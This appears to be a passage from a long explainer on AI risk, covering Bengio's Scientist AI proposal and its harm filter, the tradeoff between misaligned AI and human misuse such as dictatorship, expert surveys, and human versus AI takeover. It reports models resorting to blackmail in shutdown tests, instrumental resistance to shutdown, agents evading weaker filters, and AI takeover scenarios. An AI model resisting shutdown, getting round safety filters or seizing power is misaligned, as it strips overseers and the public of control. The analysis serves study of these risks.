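Filtering does even less against surveillance, because the ruler supplies the damaging facts himself and the model only has to understand ordinary language. Preventing this use would require stopping the model from learning to read, which would make it useless for everything else. A list of forbidden subjects also couldn't cover the obedience and ordinary competence that a ruler wants from AI workers.

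Filtering training data also works less well against self-preservation, for a similar reason. In the blackmail tests, the model learned the crucial facts from emails it read during the task. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when they, too, had the missing information in front of them. Removing descriptions of off switches and monitoring systems from the training data might make it harder for a model to plan an escape in advance, but an agent that works on a company's computers can often find out how the company controls it by looking around.

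Developers might instead filter out stories in which computers resist being shut down, hoping to remove a model's inclination to do the same. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small number of documents, but works poorly for general tendencies, which it can pick up from almost anywhere. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate. Anthropic's success with stories about well-behaved AIs also came from adding text, not removing it. And filtering wouldn't remove the instrumental reason to avoid shutdown, which is that a model can't finish its task if it is shut down.

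## Building AI that has knowledge but no goals

Bengio proposes letting an AI learn as much as it can, rather than filtering facts out of it, but never training it to pursue a goal. In his 2023 post, he compared such a system to a pure physicist who reads every published result but never does an experiment.

Two years later, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set out the research plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, means to act and a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A person with total paralysis may be brilliant but has no means to act. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but it can only state probabilities, and its training gives it no preference for any outcome.

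### Theories and answers

Scientist AI's world model estimates P(theory | data), the probability that a theory is true given the data. Each theory's weight is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the data. The prior favours simple theories and halves with every extra binary digit needed to write the theory down. A theory that is ten digits longer than its rival therefore starts with 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024 of the rival's weight. If it gives the observed data 2,000 times the probability that the rival does, it ends up with about twice the rival's weight.

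The other part, the inference machine, estimates P(answer | question, data). In principle, it averages the theories' answers, each weighted by the weight of its theory. No computer can list every theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues explain this division of labour with the board game Go. The rules fit on one page of code, but playing well takes a large network, which can train on millions of games generated from the rules. An inference machine could likewise train on imaginary cases generated from the theories.

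### "Someone said it" and "it is true"

Bengio traces a language model's unwanted goals to both stages of its training, which teach it to imitate people and then to please raters. Scientist AI would treat human writing as evidence to explain. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes converting most sentences into records that a particular source said something at a particular time. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements would count as facts. The paper's example is a 2025 web page in which the Flat Earth Society states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. A language model learns to continue the page with similar claims. The trained system, called the Predictor, has to explain why the society wrote it. It must always consider the possibility that the claim is true, but it gives this explanation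 a negligible probability because so much other evidence contradicts it. Similarly, the Predictor would treat a story about a computer that fights for its life as evidence about the novelist who wrote it.

The critique *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* doubts that anyone can train such a system on human writing without also teaching it to play malicious characters. Converting the text is meant to prevent this, but Bengio and colleagues give only the requirements for the conversion, not a working method. They also assume the Predictor will learn what "it is true" means in fields where the data contain hardly any established facts. That is a large assumption for politics, where nearly everything in the record is someone's claim.

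Training must also not depend on the effects of the model's predictions. This rules out even choosing the version whose forecasts were most accurate after release, because a forecaster can improve its record by making the world more predictable. Developers can still add events that happen after release to the training data for a future model.

A toy example in the same paper shows how this limits steering. A counter moves up or down one step at a time, and each published forecast slightly changes the odds. To keep the counter at +10, a system would have to push it up from below and down from above. But the training rule treats a world and its mirror image the same, so a Predictor that fully satisfies the rule must pull towards −10 on one side as hard as it pulls towards +10 on the other, and it can't home in on +10. The protection is incomplete, because the Predictor could still home in on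 zero, which is its own mirror image.

### A filter for dangerous actions

Bengio's first practical use for an honest predictor is to check what other AI systems are about to do. An agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability of serious harm, and a program blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit that people have chosen, such as 0.1%.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm if the theory is true | Contribution to the risk |
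|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00090 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.00500 |
| All three | 1.00 | | 0.00599 |

The weighted risk is about 0.6%, six times the limit, so the filter blocks the action. Under Theory A alone, the risk would be 0.01% and the filter would allow the action. More than four fifths of the risk comes from a theory that is probably false. Bengio objects to current training methods partly because they can produce a network that relies on a single theory when several fit the data equally well.

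The filter's estimate leaves out any theory that the network fails to generate. Without theory C, the weights of the other two theories grow to about 0.91 and 0.09, and the estimate falls to 0.1%, a sixth of what it should be. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter. They would make sure that the system includes the theories human scientists have already proposed, and would set a stricter limit where its estimates are unreliable.

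Limiting the risk of each action also does little to limit the total risk of a long series. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. The 2026 paper therefore sets a second limit on the total risk from everything the system releases. It measures risk relative to giving no answer, which makes sense only where doing nothing is safe. A filter on an AI that runs a hospital ventilator, for example, would need a different rule.

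### Could goals appear anyway?

Even if nobody trains a network to want anything, training might produce a dangerous one by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of this, given certain assumptions:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If untrained networks are grouped by the size of their errors, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

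They expect R to be tiny because a catastrophe usually requires many false reassurances that fit together. Suppose a plot succeeds only if the filter wrongly approves 12 steps, and a network with no plan makes each mistake one time in ten. The chance of all 12 is one in a trillion. But this assumes the mistakes are independent. A network that misunderstood one kind of cyberattack might approve all 12 steps without plotting anything, and the proof does not cover harm from unintended mistakes.

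They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards a network for causing harm. This argument about training in general is plausible, but it is not a measurement of any network. The theorem shows what follows if C and R are small, so the case for safety depends on whether they are.

### Turning an answering machine into an agent

In spring 2023 a programmer released Auto-GPT, a fairly simple program that turned a language model into an agent by running it in a loop with software tools. Someone could do the same with Scientist AI by asking it what an agent would do next, doing that, and telling it what happened.

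In 2023, Bengio used the name "AI Scientist" only for the part of his proposed system that produces theories. He called the part that answers questions the "AI Agent", because people could use its answers to act. In the 2025 paper, "Scientist AI" covers both parts, but Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn the system into an agent, even by accident.

The instrumental reason to avoid shutdown could then return. Suppose a factory's control program repeatedly queries the Predictor for the action most likely to raise output. The Predictor may correctly predict that output will probably be higher if nobody can switch the program off. The Predictor has no preference about the result, but the program acts on the prediction. Bengio and colleagues accept that requests for plans could bring back dangerous instrumental goals, and they rely on the filter to catch them.

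This is still better than an agent whose goals are hidden in its weights, because an inspector can read the factory program and see its goals. It helps only if the owner allows inspections and leaves the filter on.

### When the answer is a plan

A system can be dangerous even if it only gives advice. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building "tool AI" instead of agents. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it displays a route and the driver decides whether to follow it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that displaying a plan adds little safety if people can't judge it. Anyone can see that a route goes through a lake, but a plan from a far more capable mind might look harmless when it isn't. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* applies this argument to Bengio's design. If someone asked the system how to cure cancer,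 its answer might include building an AI agent to do it.

Scientist AI offers a better defence against dangerous plans than a map does, because the user can ask it how likely a plan is to cause a catastrophe. An honest predictor will give its best estimate even if no human understands the plan. A second copy of the AI can also judge whether showing anyone the first copy's answer would be dangerous.

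People would still have to ask an AI without goals about the risks of their plans, and then heed its answers. Michael Dickens made this point in a comment on the 80,000 Hours (2026) interview *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*. If the system gave a certain way of building superintelligence an 88.5% chance of ending in disaster, Dickens expects that a few sensible people would stop, many others would never ask, and some would go ahead anyway for fear that somebody more reckless would get there first.

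### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast can also affect what it predicts. Suppose an AI announces a 2% chance that a bank will fail this month. Depositors leave their money where it is, and the chance stays at 2%. If the AI announces 90% instead, depositors rush to withdraw their savings, which raises the chance to 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so training for accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the AI gives, and a hidden preference could decide it.

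Researchers who studied "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, had already looked for a way to avoid this problem. One solution is to ask the AI what would happen if nobody read its answer. In the bank example, that gives 2%. But such a forecast may be wrong once people read it. If the AI predicts a traffic jam on a bridge, drivers who see the forecast will take the tunnel instead.

In the 2026 paper, the Predictor works out what would follow from each possible announcement. A separate program, the Scaffold, then uses written rules to choose among the forecasts that would come true. It might choose the least harmful one, here 2%. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that this moves the problem of multiple correct forecasts from the Predictor to the Scaffold. This is a gain because outsiders can check the Scaffold's rules, but it gives power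 to whoever writes them. A government could choose the 90% forecast for a bank that its opponents own.

### Learning without acting

People who carry lighters get lung cancer more often than people who don't. Someone who only reads the figures can't be sure whether lighters cause cancer or smokers carry lighters. An experimenter could test this by handing out lighters at random. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that an AI that never acts will get stuck on questions like this, and that agents will learn faster because they can look for information.

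A commenter replied that some useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing causes another. The critic answered that a system that relied on this would only index what people already know.

The written record is more useful than that answer implies, because it contains the results of many experiments. People can also carry out new ones that the AI suggests. Bengio and colleagues would train it to favour the experiments likely to reduce uncertainty the most. Suppose two theories are equally likely. An experiment for which both predict the same result can't help decide between them. If one theory gives a positive result a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%, the experiment provides on average 0.53 bits of information, about half of what it would take to settle the question. The system can estimate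 this in advance by picking a theory, simulating the result and repeating the process many times. The filter would reject dangerous experiments.

So somebody has to act, but it doesn't have to be the AI. The objection about speed is harder to answer, because an agent can test a program, see it fail and try again thousands of times while a human assistant is still setting up the first trial.

### Competition from agents

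The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would outperform tool AI because they can act without waiting for people and can choose what to learn from. Linch, a commenter on the 80,000 Hours interview, imagines one army that asks its AI where to aim and another that gives its AI the gun. The second army has an advantage even if both systems know the same things.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI might reason better than current models, because a system that understands causes should cope better with unfamiliar situations. It could also use much of the same data, hardware and software. His main reply to the armies example, which is more recent, is that developers could build an agent on top of the honest Predictor by asking it how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal and stay safe. He believes this agent could have the same kind of safety guarantee as the Predictor.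 But the proof in the 2026 paper covers only the Predictor, so the case for safety is weaker for the agent, which is the version most able to compete.

Governments could remove the competition by law. In 2023 Bengio suggested banning powerful autonomous systems unless their makers could prove them safe. Dickens thinks Scientist AI would be more promising after a worldwide ban on superintelligence. But companies already sell capable agents, so a ban would now have to take away products many customers use.

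### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop Scientist AI. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, or US$30 million, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. The first figure is probably in Canadian dollars, which would make the two roughly equal. The Gates Foundation later gave LawZero a large grant.

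In February 2026 Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). On 16 September they promised LawZero "up to" C$300 million (LawZero, 2026), about US$216 million, and will share the cost (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). LawZero will use the money to open an office in Berlin and set up a partnership for computing power in Canada (Soltys, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, 2026).

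LawZero's main published results are theoretical. In the spring, Bengio described two sets of experiments. In one, researchers train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, they fine-tune open-weight models to behave more like Scientist AI. Fine-tuning is quicker and could show whether a model can become more honest without becoming less capable, but it loses the mathematical guarantees because the original model learned by imitating people.

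Limited funding also constrains the filter. Bengio and colleagues say that a filter must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find a way around it. Bengio estimates that a full-scale model would cost billions of dollars, many times what the governments have promised. For now, LawZero can probably test the idea but not use it to guard the strongest agents, unless a large company or several governments adopt it.

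### In a dictator's hands

If a dictator obtained a Scientist AI that worked as intended, the AI would have no motive to deceive him or resist being switched off. It would also have no motive to protect anyone from him, and it would answer whatever he asked.

Scientist AI's honesty would make it especially useful to a dictator. If his police had a list of 100,900 people, of whom 900 had organised protests and 100,000 had organised nothing, a predictor with accurate probabilities could put the likeliest organisers at the top. Citizens who praise him out of fear confuse an ordinary model, but Scientist AI is supposed to infer why people say things, including whether they are afraid, so it would try to estimate what they privately believe. It also wouldn't flatter him, so he might avoid some of the mistakes that bring dictators down.

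The filter does not stop a dictator who controls it. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm to the designers and call the choice very difficult. A dictator could define harm as public disorder, so that the filter blocks answers that would help protesters, or he could remove the filter.

A would-be dictator using Scientist AI would still need soldiers to surround a parliament, because the system only outputs probabilities, and soldiers can hold back. An agent built on the same predictor would remove that protection by replacing them. The plan to make Scientist AI competitive by building such agents would therefore also make it more useful for a coup.

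Bengio concedes most of this. The 2025 paper lists ways to misuse the system, including designing biological weapons, writing propaganda to sway elections and modelling voters to suppress the opposition. It calls for security measures, laws and treaties because technical solutions alone can't prevent such misuse. In the April 2026 interview, he told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee he hopes for covers only harm that an AI does of its own accord.

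He also said there that a worldwide dictatorship built with AI was probably more likely than loss of control, because his own research has led him to see a way to avoid losing control by accident. He thinks a single company or government is too easy for a few people to capture, so he would prefer a coalition of countries, democracies at first, that develop advanced AI together, share the benefits and promise never to use it to dominate others. Countries that distrust one another would also need ways to check that the others were keeping the promise, and he wants governments to pay for research on this.

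## How the two dangers compare and affect each other

If Bengio's research does lead to AI that people can control, misuse by those people becomes the bigger worry. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat this as a general problem, since an AI that obeys better is less of a threat to its owner but easier for the owner to misuse.

### When obedience is the danger

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that surpasses people in virtually every mental ability. If an AGI has goals its designers didn't intend, it may take over, since power would help it reach almost any goal. If it shares its designers' goals, they can use it to take over. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that successful alignment is dangerous in this way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote his remark that a fully aligned system "tries to do what its operators want, whatever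 that is".

Misuse and AI takeover could both be catastrophic. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that reducing the two risks involves a tradeoff rather than a dilemma. Other things being equal, more alignment makes a takeover less likely and misuse more likely, but designers may sometimes be able to reduce one danger without increasing the other.

One way to do this is to choose a broader alignment target. If an AGI serves only the ten directors of a company, any of them can use it against everybody else, because it gives no weight to other people's wishes. If it serves everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody is left outside the target to be harmed. This answers Friederich's argument as a point about definitions, but it helps less in practice, because people want incompatible things and somebody has to decide how the system weighs their wishes. Anyone who can retrain the system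 can also narrow the target again.

Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might care enough about people never to attack them, yet be too unreliable to help anyone through the many steps of a coup, which would avoid both catastrophes. Another might be obedient enough to carry out one terrible order while still pursuing its own goals in the long run, which would combine the two dangers.

An AI's goals can match its controller's at one moment, which is usually called static alignment, or keep matching as the controller's goals change, which is called dynamic alignment. A new president might sincerely want fair elections and order an AI to protect them, then three years later expect to lose and want to cancel the vote. A dynamically aligned AI would help him cancel it, while a statically aligned one would keep protecting the election. But if parliament later passed a good reform of the voting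 rules, the statically aligned AI might resist that too, and people would then have to deal with an AI that defends its old goals against them.

### Training methods that also help a dictator

A model with no alignment training is too unpredictable to carry out a long plan for anyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that several methods for making models more predictable therefore also make them easier to misuse.

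The most common approach is to reward models for answers that human raters prefer. In a variant called constitutional AI, a language model does the rating. Companies use both methods to make their models helpful, honest and harmless. Only the harmlessness training keeps a helpful and honest model from assisting a poisoner, and a little fine-tuning can undo that training. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

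Representation engineering changes a network's internal activity. For example, researchers find the pattern of activity that accompanies honesty and strengthen it. Someone else could use the same technique to make the model less honest. The technique requires access to the network's internal activity, so if the model's weights are private, only the developer or someone who has stolen the weights can use it. A dictator could also force the developer to use it for him.

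Correctability, which the off-switch game was meant to encourage, has the same drawback, because an owner who can correct an AI's goals can also replace them with worse ones. An AGI with a firm goal to resist misuse might protect people from its owner. But few customers want an assistant that overrules them, and an AI able to overrule its owner could also do so for bad reasons. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that giving an AI less agency makes it less dangerous when misaligned but easier to misuse. Scientist AI fits this description, since it would have no motive to resist a dictator.

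This argument is based on reasoning about a handful of methods, and its proponents call the conclusion speculative. Nobody has measured how much any of the methods adds to the danger of misuse. Current practice offers some evidence against the conclusion, because companies train models to refuse certain requests from anyone, including the designers. However, the designers can remove this protection whenever they choose.

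### Putting both dangers into one formula

In 2023 Bengio suggested a way to estimate the combined risk in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. He asked experts to give a probability for each of four statements, assuming that society makes no relevant change to its rules:

- **A:** Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** If A is true, somebody will deliberately tell such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
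- **C:** If A is true, somebody will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of self-preservation.
- **D:** If A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk of catastrophe is then approximately:

P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D))

The middle part, the chance that at least one of B and C happens, works like the formula for many holders of a dangerous power. The table uses invented values of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.8 for D.

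| Case | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| All four values as given | 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.2 | 4.4% |
| Nobody creates a self-preserving or otherwise misaligned AI | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 3% |
| Nobody gives a malicious instruction | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 2% |
| Defences work 90% of the time | 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.1 | 2.2% |

Misaligned AI alone would create a 2% risk, but removing it lowers the total risk by only 1.4 percentage points, because in some of the cases where it would have caused a catastrophe, a malicious person would have caused one anyway. Improving the defences from 80% to 90% helps almost as much as removing every malicious instruction and is probably easier.

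Dictators fall under B because Bengio counts severe damage to democracy and human rights as a catastrophe. The formula has a single value for D, but the same defences may not work equally well against both dangers. Bengio notes that society designed its protections against crime to stop human criminals. Police protection could fail because a smarter opponent evades the police or because a dictator commands them. The formula also treats B and C as independent once A is true, but one person can cause both by building a weapon and telling it never to let anyone switch it off.

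Bengio adds that cutting the number of people with access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall risk by almost as much. This is true if dangerous instructions come from many people acting independently. In the example, the chance of B or C would fall from 44% to about 0.06%, roughly 760 times lower. But this holds only if the people who keep access are no more likely to give dangerous instructions than those who lose it. If the only remaining user is a government determined to stay in power, B may become more likely. Bengio therefore wants committees rather than individuals to make the important decisions about such systems.

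### What experts expect

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, discusses both dangers at length in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He imagines 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in a data centre in about 2027. A national security adviser would have to find out whether this "country of geniuses" had hostile aims of its own. If it only followed instructions, the adviser would have to ask who was giving them, since a dictator or a rogue company might use it to dominate the world.

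Amodei rejects both the idea that AI cannot turn on people because its makers train it to obey and the idea that it will inevitably seek power. He expects stranger failures, such as a model that decides it is in a video game and must defeat all other players. He calls misalignment a real risk but gives no probability. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei plays down the danger of losing control in his essay, partly by considering only modest advances beyond present systems. Amodei has also written that serious risks of this kind "may not be far behind" biological ones.

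Surveys provide some numbers, although these depend heavily on the questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap*, the question for each risk was "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" between 2025 and 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The experts divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

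On average, they gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm, with a margin of error from 12% to 25%, and gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance. Power centralisation was also among the five risks with the highest expected severity, but AI that pursues unintended goals was not.

This is the most direct comparison available, but the categories overlap. The top five also included "dangerous capabilities", which covers harm from misaligned AI as well as from malicious people, so some of the experts' fear of losing control probably ended up there. Power centralisation covers unfair sharing of AI's benefits as well as dictatorship. A $100 billion financial loss was enough to count as catastrophic, as was a lasting authoritarian regime or a threat to humanity's existence. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a lasting authoritarian regime may belong in the same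 category as more than 100 million deaths, rather than one million. The 18% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of an AI dictatorship. The five-year limit also favours dangers that require less advanced AI.

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in May and June 2026 how likely it was that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median answer was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. With rapid progress, the median expert also saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The question about deaths did not separate misuse from loss of control, so the figures can't show which danger is more likely. They suggest, however, that slower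 progress would make a deadly catastrophe less likely.

Most AI researchers have a bigger worry than either of these dangers. Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 of them, asking "What one thing most worries you about AI?", according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, while 3% named out-of-control AI that threatens human existence.

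A 2023 survey had given a very different impression by asking for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Half of the researchers who answered said 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part because he thought the questions assumed the threat. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud. Malicious use also includes far more than dictatorship, so the 11% is weak evidence about rulers.

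People who work on extreme risks increasingly want to focus on human takeover. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked 59 of them in February 2026 whether their community should direct "more or less resources" towards each kind of risk. Forty-three wanted more for AI-enabled human takeover, which scored 0.78 on a scale from −2 to 2. Misaligned AI scored −0.14, and the negative score came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032. These answers don't show which danger respondents think is more likely, since they may want more resources for human takeover because it has received too little attention so far. A commenter pointed out that the organisers had invited people with similar views and recommended memos about human takeover.

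### Which would be worse

Whether the tradeoff is worth making depends on how bad each outcome would be, as well as how likely it is. Suppose a training method cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 2% but raises the chance of a human takeover from 3% to 6%. If the two are equally bad, the method is clearly worth using, because the total falls from 13% to 8%. If a human takeover is three times as bad, the weighted total rises from 19 to 20, and the method does slightly more harm than good. The method breaks even when a human takeover is about 2.7 times as bad as an AI takeover.

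The worst outcome of an AI takeover is human extinction, which is irreversible, but an AI could also take over and leave people alive. In the discussion of the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, one participant quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would kill about half of all living people, with a 25% chance of extinction within 300 years. If so, the most likely result is permanent disempowerment, in which survivors live on the AI's terms. They could not undo this themselves, though an AI that cared about them might treat them well or even return some power.

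A tyrant's subjects might one day be free again. Even a dictatorship with only a 0.5% chance of falling each year has less than a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years. A tyranny is permanent only if AI reduces that yearly risk almost to zero. A ruler who leaves machines to enforce his laws after his death might achieve this, and his regime would then be as hard to reverse as an AI takeover.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) that a human could well be a worse ruler than an AI. He calls the piece a rough research note. Evolution and everyday life often reward people for selfishness, he says, whereas developers reward AI systems for kindness and can monitor their behavior much more closely. He finds today's models more patient and honest than most people.

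But most people and most AI systems will never seize power, so Davidson compares the ones that would. This can reverse the result. Suppose five people score 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 for decency, and five AI systems score 0, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The AI systems average 6.6 and the people 5, but if only those that score below 4 seize power, the human usurper scores 3 and the AI scores 0. Davidson thinks AI values may vary widely because people know much less about them than about human values. An AI takeover would also be evidence that training had failed.

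Davidson then gives reasons to think the AI would not be so bad. Whether an AI seizes power may depend mostly on whether it accepts rules and correction, and its other values could still be fairly good. A human who seizes power is likely to be self-obsessed and manipulative, and may be vengeful or sadistic. An AI would also probably make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a human ruler could avoid some of them by taking an AI's advice. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

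He accepts that his evidence from current models may not hold for later ones. Companies now train AI more and more on tasks that software grades automatically, such as writing programs. That could produce systems that care about little except finishing work on time. Such a system might fill the future with things of no value to anyone, even if it did nothing cruel.

Davidson also posted the argument on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, and several readers disagreed. One replied that reinforcement learning often produces goals quite different from the intended ones, and that an AI with unpredictable goals is much more likely to wipe out humanity. The commenter argued that hardly any competent human wants that, because most of what people want, even being feared, requires other people. The commenter added that things may still get better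 as long as people survive under a tyrant.

Another reader answered that no human has ever had that much power, so there is little historical evidence of how one would use it. Hitler needed other people to fight and work for him. A ruler who could replace people with machines that were more obedient and better company might kill nearly everyone. Others added that a ruler willing to inflict severe suffering could be worse than extinction.

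The replies are strongest on extinction and the chance of recovery, while Davidson is more convincing about cruelty. His argument gives little reason to abandon alignment. He only leans towards his conclusion, and in the example above a human takeover would have to be nearly three times as bad before the training did more harm than good. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also say that the tradeoff alone does not justify giving up on alignment. One LessWrong reader pointed out that more alignment research matters most where alignment only just succeeds or fails. An AI that is only slightly misaligned may keep some human values, which would make that failure less terrible than the average one.

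### How one danger can lead to the other

Rulers may accept risks with AI that nobody else would accept. Suppose a dictator believes that his human guards have a 10% chance of overthrowing him this year. AI guards would reduce this to 1% but add a 3% chance that he loses control of them. His total risk of losing power falls from 10% to about 4%, so he replaces the guards. Everyone else now faces a lower risk of a palace coup, which might not have harmed them, but a new risk of a rogue army. In a democracy, a parliament or a newspaper could object, but a dictator can silence both.

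A successful dictator also makes it easier for a misaligned AI to take over, by concentrating control in one place. If one model runs the army, the police and the power stations, it only has to stop obeying, whereas in a country with human soldiers it would have to trick or persuade many people. A misaligned AI might even help an ambitious politician gain power so that it ends up in that position.

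Fear that a rival will use AI to dominate the world can lead a country to rush its own AI, which raises the risk of losing control of it. Suppose each of two countries could reduce the risk of a rogue AI from 10% to 4% by testing for another six months. If only one waits, there is a 40% chance that the other gets a decisive lead, and a 50% chance that it would then use this lead to dominate the world. Waiting alone therefore lowers the risk of a rogue AI by 6 percentage points but adds a 20% risk of domination by the rival, so both countries rush. If both had waited, neither would have fallen behind, and the risk of a rogue AI would have been 4% instead of 10%.

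Amodei reasons much like one of these countries. If companies in democracies slowed down, he writes in *The Adolescence of Technology*, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he sees no way to persuade them to stop. His company would lose money from a slowdown, but that doesn't make him wrong about other countries. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* replies that he should ask whether a rival is aggressive, because a government that represses its own people is not necessarily a threat to others. In the example, if the chance that the rival would use its lead to dominate the world is 5% instead of 50%, waiting alone adds a risk of only 2 percentage points, and each country does better to finish its tests.

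People close to these decisions expect the rush to continue. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) surveyed 111 national security professionals for *AI and the Future of National Security*. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, safety will probably keep coming second to rapid development and deployment. The survey closed before the agents' break-ins of summer 2026, and the lead author is sure they would have influenced the answers.

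Fear of rogue AI can also give governments a reason to watch everyone. A reader of Davidson's essay considered how governments could respond to technologies that make attack easier than defence, and found that every adequate response looked like "a dystopian totalitarian surveillance state". The reader suggested letting people's AI systems inspect one another's computers and report only what exceeded an agreed limit. The government would learn less this way, but whoever set the limit could later lower it to catch dissidents.

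Governments can check a few huge data centres for unauthorised AI training and learn almost nothing about ordinary citizens, but checking every laptop would reveal a great deal about them. If better methods let people build dangerous AI with less computing power, governments will have a stronger reason to move from checking data centres to checking laptops. A ruler who already wants to search people's laptops for other reasons has a reason to exaggerate the danger from AI.

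### Measures that reduce both dangers

The table shows the probable effects of some measures.

| Measure | Danger from misaligned AI | Danger from misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing the race between companies or states | Falls | Falls |
| Independent inspection before release | Falls | Falls |
| Better protection of model weights against theft | Falls | Falls, except from insiders |
| Training AI to follow its owner more closely | Falls | Rises |
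| Publishing the weights of powerful models | Uncertain | Insiders lose their monopoly, but more people can carry out attacks |
| Restricting powerful AI to one project | Probably falls | Depends on who controls the project |
| Watching everyone's computers | Falls | Rises if the watchers want power |

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that most social measures help with both dangers or at least don't increase either. Besides slower development and outside inspection, they suggest clear legal liability for harm and a duty on companies to explain in writing why a system is safe. Firms that rent out computing power could also have to check who their customers are. They expect such measures to have more effect on misuse than on a sudden AI takeover. Laws may not be able to stop a very powerful AI that has already decided to take over, but a human plotter depends on access, money and the behaviour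 of other people.

The effect of a safety measure can depend on who governs. A register of everyone who rents powerful computers helps an honest regulator find a terrorist, but it also helps a dictator find a newspaper that is using AI to investigate him. An inspector whom the president can dismiss may overlook a model's secret loyalty to the president. These measures therefore reduce both dangers only while courts and parliaments can check the people who enforce them. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation above 10% even if governments and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

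Some technical work may also avoid the tradeoff. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour research on robustness, which keeps a system's behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations and when people try to trick it. Robustness makes a model harder for outsiders to misuse but doesn't give its owner a new way to steer it. It can still backfire, because a perfectly stable system with badly chosen goals would be very hard to correct. They also see promise in AI control, which means methods for limiting what a system can do even if it is misaligned. These methods could also help catch human plotters if combined with information about who is using which AI system and how.

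They also recommend that safety tests cover misuse by a model's designers and by people who have stolen it, as well as by ordinary customers. Asking a model for a poison recipe tests how it responds to an ordinary customer. To test whether it would help with a coup, a tester has to give it orders in the name of the company's chief executive, and must be able to publish the result without the chief executive's permission.
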